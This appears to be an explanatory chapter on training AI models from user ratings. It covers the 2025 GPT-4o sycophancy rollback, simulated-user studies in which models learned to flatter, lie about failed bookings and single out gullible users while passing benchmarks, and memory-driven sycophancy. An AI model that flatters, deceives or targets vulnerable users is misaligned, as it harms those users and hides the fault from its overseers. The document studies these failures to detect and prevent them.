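Bias in ratings is harmful when it favours one kind of answer, such as a flattering one, over another. A bias that affects every answer equally does little damage, because training compares answers, and adding the same amount to every reward does not change the best model under the KL formula.

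A standard way to check raters is to see whether they agree with each other, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this does not remove a bias the raters share.

### Why approval and benefit differ

Approval is how highly a user rates an answer when they receive it. Benefit is how much the answer helps them, judged by what they would say after learning the facts and seeing the results. Suppose a user hopes that cooked rice left on the counter overnight is still safe to eat. They may give a thumbs up to an assistant that says yes, and may be ill the next day.

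One reason for the difference is that people like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 people in the United States considered personal conflicts. In two, participants imagined being someone an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 participants chatted with a model about a conflict in their own lives.

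Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In comparisons between AI replies, they also rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. After discussing a real conflict with the sycophantic model, they felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. The ratings modestly favoured the replies that made people less willing to make amends.

These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and did not include a neutral reply. In the live chats, the model also had only the participant's side, so some of its agreement may have been justified.

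Users also rate answers before they know how things will turn out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used an automatic classifier to find conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The conversations it flagged received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

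Approval was also above average where users had apparently come to believe something false. But it was well below average where users had already acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not fit their values. Those conversations often contained signs of regret, for example from people who had sent a message Claude had written for them. Ratings can therefore reflect harm if the user notices it before rating the conversation. They will probably miss regret that comes a week later, because by then the user has either already rated the conversation or never will.

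The study cannot show how the same users would have rated a better answer. The classifier also made mistakes, although the pattern was consistent across subjects.

Some problems are invisible to the user. If an assistant reports that it has booked a flight when the booking failed, the user may give it a thumbs up and discover the failure only at the airport.

Finally, people who rate answers differ from people who don't. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of a chat tool for programmers rated only about 0.6% of its responses. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found ratings on fewer than 2% of reports. It measured success by clicks on links instead, partly because people who clicked were more likely to return than people who left a thumbs up.

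The effect of this selection on approval is easiest to calculate with odds:

measured odds = true odds × (rating rate of satisfied users / rating rate of dissatisfied users)

In the earlier example of a million recipe readers, the true odds of approval were 4 to 1, but dissatisfied readers were 20 times as likely to rate. The measured odds were therefore 1 to 5, or 17% approval. Suppose a new version flatters people, which makes satisfied readers three times as likely to press thumbs up without satisfying anyone new. Measured approval rises to 38%, and the company concludes that the new version is much better.

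The mix of raters can also change. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of potentially harmful conversations in Claude's rating data rose between late 2024 and late 2025. One of several explanations they consider is that better models had fewer basic failures, so users had less to complain about and personal conversations became a larger share of what users rated.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

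OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded late on Sunday by changing the model's system prompt. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's checks before launch had not stopped the problem. The update generally did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

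OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if each change looks harmless. Suppose the existing rewards favour an honest correction over agreement by 0.3 units, and each of three changes adds 0.12 units in favour of agreement. With one change, correction still leads by 0.18 units, and with two it leads by 0.06. With all three, agreement leads by 0.06, and training starts to make the model more agreeable. (Meta's early goodbyes also came from giving more weight to users' reactions.)

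Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees said that users in the A/B tests preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users.

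The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether users liked the answers. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic answers higher and were more inclined to return. Testing HH on ten times as many users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
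- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some updates early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the incident, that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with regrets that appear after a few days, but might not if a user has enjoyed being flattered for months.

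### What OpenAI's account leaves open

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weight of the thumbs reward, the number of ratings behind it, or results from training without it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from ratings. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the release process did not measure sycophancy, so this is weak evidence that any of them was harmless.

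It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. The longer account describes an additional reward, while the first explanation describes thumbs ratings as a general way OpenAI taught its models. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in another way, such as selecting training examples.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which supports the view that ratings played a large part. But they also report that the version OpenAI restored, a late-March update called GG, was sycophantic too. If the thumbs reward first arrived with HH, something else must have made GG sycophantic. Memory is one possible cause. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

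The accounts also differ on how much warning OpenAI had. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both can be true if the discussion was not part of formal testing, but some employees evidently understood the problem before launch.

### Training on simulated users

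The GPT-4o incident had several possible causes, so it cannot show what user ratings do on their own. The main controlled study of that question came out the year before. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. They trained it on feedback from simulated users, played by other language models, in repeated rounds of KTO:

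1. The model held 160 conversations in each environment, and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10.
2. The ten best-rated conversations counted as thumbs up, and the ten worst as thumbs down.
3. One pass of KTO on those examples produced a new model, which went into the next round.

The team tried four settings in which ratings could reward harmful behaviour:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
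| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage the wish and sometimes give practical tips |
| Booking a ticket | Hiding the fact that the booking tool had failed | Lie that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | Leading the user to take the risk, which the simulation made enjoyable | Leave out the dangers and encourage the user |
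| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. All the users in these runs gave exploitable feedback, meaning they could approve of a harmful reply.

The team then repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of exploitable and non-exploitable users. Notes about each user, similar to a chatbot's memory, described the exploitable ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

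### Why 2% was enough

Suppose 2% of users are exploitable, and a harmful reply raises an exploitable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. If the model gave harmful replies to everyone, the average rating would fall by 3.84 points. If it gave them only to the exploitable users, the average would rise by 0.08 points. That gain is tiny, but no other policy in this example has a higher average, so training that maximises ratings would lead the model to target exploitable users.

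The formula for the best model under a KL penalty also does not include the size of the group of users. It calculates the probabilities of answers to each prompt from the rewards for that prompt. A smaller group provides fewer examples, which may slow learning, but it does not change the behaviour that training moves towards.

The model needs some way to recognise exploitable users. If a harmful reply raises an exploitable user's rating as much as it lowers anyone else's, it raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. When 2% of users are exploitable, the model needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. A note that calls someone gullible might be strong enough, but an anxious tone probably isn't.

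The change barely showed up when Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two standard sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark. Scores often stayed about the same even for models trained only with exploitable users, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no worse than the original. The benchmark prompts include things like quiz questions and requests for comments on a poem, without notes about a gullible user. Like a backdoor, the harmful behaviour can stay hidden when its trigger is absent, although no attacker planted it.

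A company could run a million benchmark prompts without finding the problem, but 200 randomly chosen conversations from the product would have a 98% chance of including at least one exploitable user. Someone would still have to notice the bad reply, because it would hardly affect the average score.

The model's own explanations didn't help much either. When the team had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

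### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. The first was to mix general safety examples into every round of training. In therapy-style chats this helped only a little, even when safety examples made up to 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made the gain in safety look larger than it was.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, reject harmful conversations before training. The team tested four versions of this filter:

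- a general instruction to identify harm
- a longer set of principles
- a five-point harm scale
- the general instruction again, with rejected conversations used as bad examples instead of thrown away

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of it was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The judge had access to the failed booking, and its instructions warned about hidden errors, but it still missed many of these replies.

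In therapy-style chats and political questions, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones the judge accepted.

Even after an accurate judge filters out harmful conversations, the training set can be bad if the company then keeps only the best-rated conversations. Suppose 80 of 160 conversations are harmful and the judge rejects 95% of the harmful ones, leaving four, or about 5% of the accepted conversations. If the company uses the ten best-rated conversations as positive examples, and users rate those four highly enough to be included, 40% of the positive examples will be harmful. The company should therefore measure how much harm remains after selection as well as after filtering.

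### How far the results carry over

The experiments included no real users, and some simulations were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool failed every time, and taking a harmful risk led to a good experience. Williams and colleagues present their work as evidence that manipulation can emerge, not as an estimate of how often it would. They argue that perfect realism is unnecessary, because a small minority of users who reward harmful replies could be enough to produce manipulation.

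The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and the ratings of Claude make it more plausible that such users exist, but neither study shows that training on real ratings would teach a model to single them out. The GPT-4o case is evidence from a live product, but the public accounts describe broad sycophancy rather than a model that behaved well with most people and badly with a few.

Another objection is that the notes made exploitable users too easy to recognise. The team tested less obvious clues, including one run where users differed only in whether they liked red or blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" in the earlier notes had made it more careful. In another run, exploitable and other users opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with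 exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

These tests address only part of the objection, because half of their users were exploitable. In the example above, any clue that makes a user more likely than not to be exploitable is enough when half of users are exploitable, but the clue has to be far stronger when only 2% are. The 2% result therefore depends on fairly explicit notes about users, which a product with a detailed memory might have but a simple chatbot would not.

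Larger models did not clearly solve the problem. Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens then adapted three of the four settings for 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and measured how much more harmful each model became with exploitable users than with others.

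Larger models were less likely to target exploitable users in therapy-style chats, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. But they were more likely to when advising on risky actions (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). When the team told the models in the advice setting that they were therapists, the link between size and harm disappeared. The therapist role may have prompted caution, and larger models may also have been better at detecting when a user wanted validation.

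The protection in therapy-style chats seems to come from safety training rather than model size. Two 7-billion-parameter models without that training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Safety benchmarks were mostly weak predictors of harmful behaviour. Of the seven tested, the sycophancy benchmark was the best predictor, but it was a strong one only in the advice setting.

The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Each run had 600 prompts and five answers per prompt, so a harmful answer that the model gives once in 1,000 tries would come up only about three times. The 2024 method searched 160 conversations for the most extreme ratings, which gave rare harmful replies a better chance of entering the training data. A company that uses ratings to select its most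 popular conversations should be especially careful.

This extension has important limitations. Its users were still simulated, half of them were exploitable, and all the models dated from 2024 or earlier. A second language model used to predict users' satisfaction often disagreed with the first.

In a test of a more recent company system, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to take over a user's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. They selected answers with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection did not reduce or substantially increase the share of answers that took over the user's judgement. This result is more reassuring than the raw thumbs ratings, but the reward model did not correct the problem.

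### What more ratings and smaller updates can fix

A small bias in ratings can have a large effect on behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses prompts in which the user believes something false. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user gets a reward g units higher than every answer that corrects the mistake. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(g/β).

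Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer the agreeable answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, that makes g about 0.2. If each update starts from the previous model and the bias stays the same, the model agrees this often:

| β | After one update | After ten updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 32% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 76% | Almost 100% |

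A larger sample makes the ratings more likely to favour agreement over correction. With 20 comparisons, there is about a 25% chance that most will favour the correction, so random error might push the model the right way. With 10,000, the majority will almost certainly favour agreement.

Smaller updates reduce the harm from each release and give the company more time to notice the problem. In this example, though, the model still moves in the same direction, and ten small updates can do more damage than one larger one. An exception is when a few agreeable answers have extremely high scores. Shapira and colleagues show that these answers can make a model more sycophantic under strong optimisation, even if corrections score higher on average. A larger β would then prevent the problem rather than delay it.

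A more direct solution is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeable answers just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training. In the example, the penalty would be 0.2 units. The company would need to recognise when a user is mistaken, because penalising agreement with users who are right would make the assistant needlessly contrary.

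*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove this bias, because the fault lies in the kind of signal. That is convincing for more ratings of the same kind, but other evidence can reveal the bias. A company could collect pairs of answers in which fact-checkers know one is wrong, and measure how often users prefer the wrong answer when it agrees with them. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 1,050 judgements, by the earlier formula for comparisons. A larger sample is useful here because it measures the bias, which the company can then correct for.

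More data can also expose harm to small groups if reviewers look at those groups separately. If 2% of users are exploitable, reviewers would need to read about 2,500 random conversations to find 50 with such users. They could find 50 much sooner by searching for signs of vulnerability, such as users asking the assistant's permission for everyday decisions. The company could also catch later regrets by asking a random sample of users, a week afterwards, whether the advice had helped.

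## Changing the model for one user only

A company does not have to choose between cups and grams for everyone. It can give cups to the users who ask for them and leave the shared model as it is. There is a good argument for making a personal update like this much larger than a shared one:

1. A rating is far better evidence of what its author wants than of what a million other people want.
2. If the company misreads the rating, only its author gets worse answers, and that person can complain again.
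3. People who send dishonest ratings spoil only their own assistant.
4. Therefore, one or two ratings can justify a complete change for the person who gave them.

This argument is convincing for cups, but it assumes that users notice when their answers get worse and that nobody else depends on those answers. It also treats each mistake as separate. If a company's method for personal updates goes wrong for 5% of a million users, 50,000 people get a worse assistant, even though each bad update affects only one of them.

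### Four ways to adapt to one user

The simplest way is an instruction that the user writes, such as "always use cups". With a memory, the software writes the notes itself.

A profile is a short list of numbers that describes a user's tastes. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, fit one inside a shared reward model. The user's reward for answer y to prompt x is

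r(x,y) = λ₁φ₁(x,y) + λ₂φ₂(x,y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x,y)

The functions φ score traits of an answer, such as its formality or length. They are the same for everyone, and the company learns them from many users' comparisons. The numbers λ represent how much one user cares about each trait, so the company only has to estimate these for a new user. To use the profile, the company can have the model write several answers and send the one with the highest reward.

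A personal adapter goes further, because it changes the weights that the model uses for one person.

| Method | What the company stores | What it needs from the user | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Text the user wrote | A sentence or two | Users have to know what they want and describe it |
| Memory | Notes taken from chats | Nothing extra | Notes can be wrong, or affect answers where they don't belong |
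| Profile | A few numbers | About 5 to 20 comparisons | Misses tastes that the shared functions don't cover |
| Personal adapter | A small set of weights | Often 50 or more examples | Can damage other skills, and nobody can read it |

Profiles can work better than instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both on simulated users, using instructions that the real participants in an earlier study had written for themselves. Answers that followed the instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. Answers based on a profile did so 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. Training a separate reward model for each user took about 25 times as much data to match the profile.

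Separate training may still be worthwhile for people who give a lot of feedback. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained between 16 and 29 shared adapters for each of three tasks, each specialising in one quality of an answer. They then mixed the adapters in different proportions for different simulated users. After 100 comparisons, users preferred their own mixture to an equal mixture in 92% of decided cases for X-ray summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. But the personal mixture won only 38%, 8% and 36% of the time against a model trained separately on the same 100 comparisons.

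### Starting from the population

A new user has given no ratings, so a personal update has to start from something other than that user's feedback. *PerSPL* (2026) describes the basic difficulty that a population model can combine everyone's judgements, while a personal model has to learn from one person's short history. Learning from that history alone makes the model overreact to it, but treating all users alike wastes it.

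Partial pooling first estimates a new user's preferences from the population's average, then departs from that average as evidence about the user grows. It is the credibility formula applied to one person. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) includes a standard version, which treats each user's preferences as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution. The company estimates the distribution's mean and spread from existing users, then uses them as the prior for the next user.

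The spread determines how strong a personal update should be. Suppose 30% of users want cups, and everyone chooses their favourite unit 95% of the time. The company first expects a new user to choose cups 32% of the time. If the user chooses cups once, the estimate rises to 85%, and after a second time it rises to 94%. Here k is only about 0.3, because users differ greatly and each is consistent.

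Users may differ much less on whether a recipe should open with a summary. If average approval is 80% and k is 100, one thumbs-down lowers the estimated approval for that user only to 79.2%. The user probably disliked something about that particular summary. One rating therefore justifies a complete personal change for units but not for summaries.

Researchers have built partial pooling in several ways. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) represents a new user as a weighted mixture of earlier users. Each answer the new user gives increases the weight of earlier users who would have answered the same way. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) instead look for a good starting profile. For each user, their software takes a small training step from it, tests the result on that user's other comparisons, and adjusts the starting profile so that the next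 such step works better. A new user then needs only one or a few steps.

In the system that Shen and colleagues built, a user who has given no feedback gets the equal mixture of adapters. When they dropped the prior and used the mixture that best fitted the user's choices, the simulated users usually liked the answers more. After 100 comparisons, the mixture with the prior won only 28%, 45% and 43% of the time against the one without it in the three tasks. The mixtures without the prior varied more from one sample of feedback to another, but a company might accept that for harmless matters of style.

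### How many answers a profile needs

In tests with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found that five answers from a user were enough to make a personal reward model better than a shared one. The user answered each question by choosing between two responses. When the software picked the pairs for which its prediction of the user's choice was least certain, 15 questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

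They then tried the method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of answers to build a profile, then 15 more pairs that each contained a GPT-4o answer and a personalised version of it. The volunteers chose the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). That is a real improvement, but they still preferred the standard answer about a third of the time.

Shen and colleagues saw gains in all three tasks after 10 comparisons. But after 10 or even 25 comparisons, their estimates of what a user cared about were hardly more certain than before any feedback. A profile can therefore improve the answers even if it describes the person poorly.

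Results on existing data from real people are much weaker. Cai and colleagues tested how well reward models predicted the choices of 1,287 people who had compared chatbot answers, with about six conversations per person. A shared model was right 64.4% of the time. Their personalised method reached 64.9% with the same underlying model and 65.3% with a newer one. Six other personalised versions scored between 61.5% and 64.4%, so none beat the shared model. In a second dataset, with 40 people and more comparisons from each, their method's advantage was still only one or two percentage points.

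For the worst-served tenth of users in the larger dataset, the new method was right only about 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Part of this is luck, since each person supplied few test comparisons, but average accuracy can rise even when a personal update makes some users worse off.

Simulated users probably make personalisation look easier than it is. In one of the datasets that Shenfeld and colleagues used, each simulated user had only two fixed traits, such as a liking for short answers. Real people's choices also depend on the subject, their mood and whether the answer is right. Using language models as judges is another weak point. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), scores from the stronger AI judges and specially trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers.

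### Learning from what the user says next

Users often explain what was wrong with an answer in their next message, which gives a company more to learn from than a thumbs-down. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a way to train on these messages without ratings or a reward model:

1. The model answers a prompt, and the user replies.
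2. The software runs the same model on the same prompt again, with the user's reply added as a hint. It does not need a new answer. It only calculates how probable each token of the original answer would have been with the hint.
3. For each token, it compares the probability with the hint to the probability without it.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the hint raised its probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

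In symbols, the signal for token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = log(π(yᵢ|x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ|x, y₍<ᵢ₎))

Here x is the conversation so far, o is the user's reply and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before the token. Suppose the assistant wrote "250 grams" and gave "grams" a probability of 95%. If the user replies "cups, please", the probability of "grams" with the hint might be 5%. The signal is then log(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9, and training makes "grams" less likely next time. If the user changes the subject instead, the probability might be 94% and the signal about −0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues found this pattern in their examples. When a user asked for an email and then posed an unrelated multiplication problem, the signals were close to zero throughout the email.

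One test of personalisation used a 4-billion-parameter model that summarised posts for a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly writing. The trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. At 16 interactions per batch, 50 interactions are only about three training steps. The trained model also matched, and sometimes beat, the original model when the original's prompt included a full description of the user's tastes.

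In another run, the simulated user's preferences flipped to their opposites after 250 interactions, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. A third experiment introduced three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each. The model learned the later ones without losing the earlier ones.

These win rates measure style alone, because the AI judge had instructions to ignore factual correctness. An update that made the summaries shorter and less accurate could have scored just as well. The simulated user also commented on every answer and always had a clear preference, which few real users do.

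The method has no equivalent of shrinkage, because the size of the signal depends on how much a message changes the model's predictions, not on how often the user has said the same thing. It also relies on the model to react sensibly to the message. If a user wrongly insists that a dose is safe and the message makes the model agree, training would make that error persist. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish helpful signals from hostile ones, and that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

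### Small models retrained every night

The argument for strong personal updates depends on what happens after weeks of them, and few studies have tested this. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave each small language model an adapter and retrained the adapter every night on that day's work. The study had 127 runs, most lasting 14 days and some up to a year. Each run in the main experiments simulated a personal assistant with one user.

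In most runs the assistant, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, shopped in a simulated online store. It attempted 30 purchases a day, and the simulated user reacted to each one. A judge then decided which attempts had gone well enough to become lessons for that night's training. Kongsilp measured progress on 50 separate shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100:

| What chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
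| --- | --- |
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's comments | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14 |

Models that judged their own work reached an average of 55 by day 7, then lost most of the gain. With so few runs, their final score was not reliably better than no training. After a year, five models that judged themselves with the user's comments averaged 5, while the one trained on true outcomes scored 61. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, three of them meant to protect earlier learning, and scores declined with all four.

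A deployed assistant usually has no access to the true outcome, so Kongsilp built a separate small model to judge it from the user's reactions. This model stayed fixed during each run so that the assistant's training could not corrupt it. The second version used simulated users who behaved more like real people, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. In those runs, the small model had scored between one and three polite thank-yous as successes. One user had asked for loafers, received nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. The small model gave this the highest possible score, so the assistant trained on a failure. The three collapsed runs ended with scores between 0 and 3, while the other two reached 55 and 57.

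One failure could do so much damage because there were so few lessons. In runs that used a reader, the first night's training included at most six. Across the three versions of the reader, that training included a failed attempt in seven of 20 runs, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Waiting for five new lessons before training, and giving long attempts no extra weight, reduced collapses from three to two.

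Even a careful reader would accept some failures when failures are common. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 6 of its 30 tasks on the first day, and the reader accepts half of the successes but only 3% of the failures. The first night's training would then include, on average, three successes and 0.7 failures, and about half of all users would have at least one failure in theirs. Each user's harm would be limited to that user, but if a million people had assistants like this, the company would have harmed hundreds of thousands of them.

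The third version of Kongsilp's reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, then whether it was positive. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also identified fewer real approvals (59% instead of 70%). Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single polite give-up.

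The four good runs then declined, scoring between 9 and 22 by day 60. Failures still made up at most 10% of their lessons, but the models received only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for models trained on true outcomes. Nobody knows why the runs declined. The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible cause, although some earlier runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting a model to two verified successes a day.

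Across 97 of the 14-day runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation ρ = −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces more failures to learn from. The results from the first night are better evidence, since all the models started from about the same level.

In a customer-service experiment, simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database where the assistant was supposed to make changes. They often thanked the assistant sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the lessons it learned from were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Reading the customers' reactions more accurately could not have prevented this, because the customers did not know when the assistant had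 failed.

Correct lessons could also make a model worse at some tasks. When only true successes became lessons, about three quarters came from airline tasks, which were the easiest for the models. The larger model's airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on phone-service tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. A personal adapter could similarly improve at its user's everyday requests and get worse at other tasks.

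These experiments used tiny models and no real users. In the shop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase at all. They bought something in 19% of test tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of correct lessons, but their purchases matched the requests no better. Larger models may judge themselves better and collapse less easily. Users who can't see a failure would still be a problem for models of any size.

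### How memory can make a model agree too much

Memory avoids the risks of retraining, but it can still change a model's judgement. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, for an average of 90 messages each. They then asked several models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a memory profile drawn from a student's chats, and measured how often the advice avoided suggesting that the person was at fault.

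Memory profiles increased this kind of sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added conversations were synthetic and had nothing to do with the user, which suggests that a long context alone can make a model more agreeable.

The way software writes its notes seems to be part of the problem. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and later asked a model a question on the same subject. They counted how often the user's belief changed an answer that the model had got right without any history. For GPT-5.2, the results were:

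| What the model received | Moral questions | Science and medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

The commercial memory systems Mem0, MemOS and Zep compress a conversation into a few short notes, which may record what the user believed but leave out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported or criticised the mistaken moral view. But when the user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

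When the user had been right and the model wrong, the notes also corrected 72% to 87% of the model's mistakes on moral questions. The systems therefore pass on users' beliefs whether or not they are true. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by including the assistant's side of the conversation when writing notes, or by storing a summary of the whole conversation.

Switching memory off reduces sycophancy but doesn't eliminate it. In *PersistBench* (2026), about 30% of answers to prompts designed to test for sycophancy still failed when the model had no memories. That figure may be too high, because the AI judge had access to the user's stored beliefs even when the model did not.

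A true note can also do harm when a model uses it where it isn't relevant. *OP-Bench* (2026) calls this over-personalisation and includes cases where a model agrees that it remembers something the user never said. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether models rely on old notes when a task needs evidence or newer information. An assistant that knows a user likes cup measurements in recipes should not use them in instructions for a chemistry experiment. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests whether a model can both recall a preference and decide when it is relevant. A company can make that decision easier by storing "prefers cups in recipes" rather than "prefers cups".

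Notes about a user's character are riskier than notes about their preferred units of measurement. A note that someone is lonely might help an assistant respond kindly, but a model trained on ratings could use it to target that person. Such targeting occurred in a simulation where 2% of users were exploitable.

### Which behaviours should stay the same for everyone

A behaviour is suitable for a strong personal update if the user can judge the result and would bear most of the cost of a mistake. This covers many requests, including some that a shared model serves badly, such as a blind user's need for answers without tables. It excludes several others:

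| Behaviour | Should it be personal? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units, length, tone and layout | Yes | The user can see a mistake and correct it |
| Amount of encouragement or criticism | Within limits | Users may reward flattery that harms them |
| Political explanations | The level of detail, but not the facts | Users may not notice what the model leaves out |
| Medical and other factual claims | No | A belief does not become true because a user holds it |
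| Reports of whether a task succeeded | No | The user often cannot check |
| Security of code and limits on dangerous help | No | Other people may bear the harm |

Facts about a user can still change the correct answer. The dose an assistant recommends for a child should depend on the child's weight, but not on the parent's opinion about the right dose.

Political explanations are a difficult case because personalisation can be subtle. Jain and colleagues found that models reflected users' political views more strongly only when they could infer those views from earlier chats. Of the students, 71% judged that GPT 4.1 Mini had inferred their views at least somewhat accurately. A user who never stated a political preference to the assistant might not realise that its explanations had shifted.

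Dishonest users generally spoil only their own assistant, but someone could use personal updates to train an assistant to help with fraud, which would harm other people. The company should therefore apply the same safety checks to the answers of every personal version, including those changed through an adapter.

### How personal feedback gets into the shared model

Personal and shared updates are hard to separate because the shared parts of a profile system also come from users' feedback. In the method by Cai and colleagues, training adjusts each user's weights, then uses the results to adjust the starting profile and the shared reward functions. It also gives more influence to the users whose choices are hardest to predict. This helps people with unusual needs, but someone who sent deliberately strange ratings would look just as hard to predict and would gain influence too. The company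 therefore needs an influence cap here too, whenever it retrains the shared parts.

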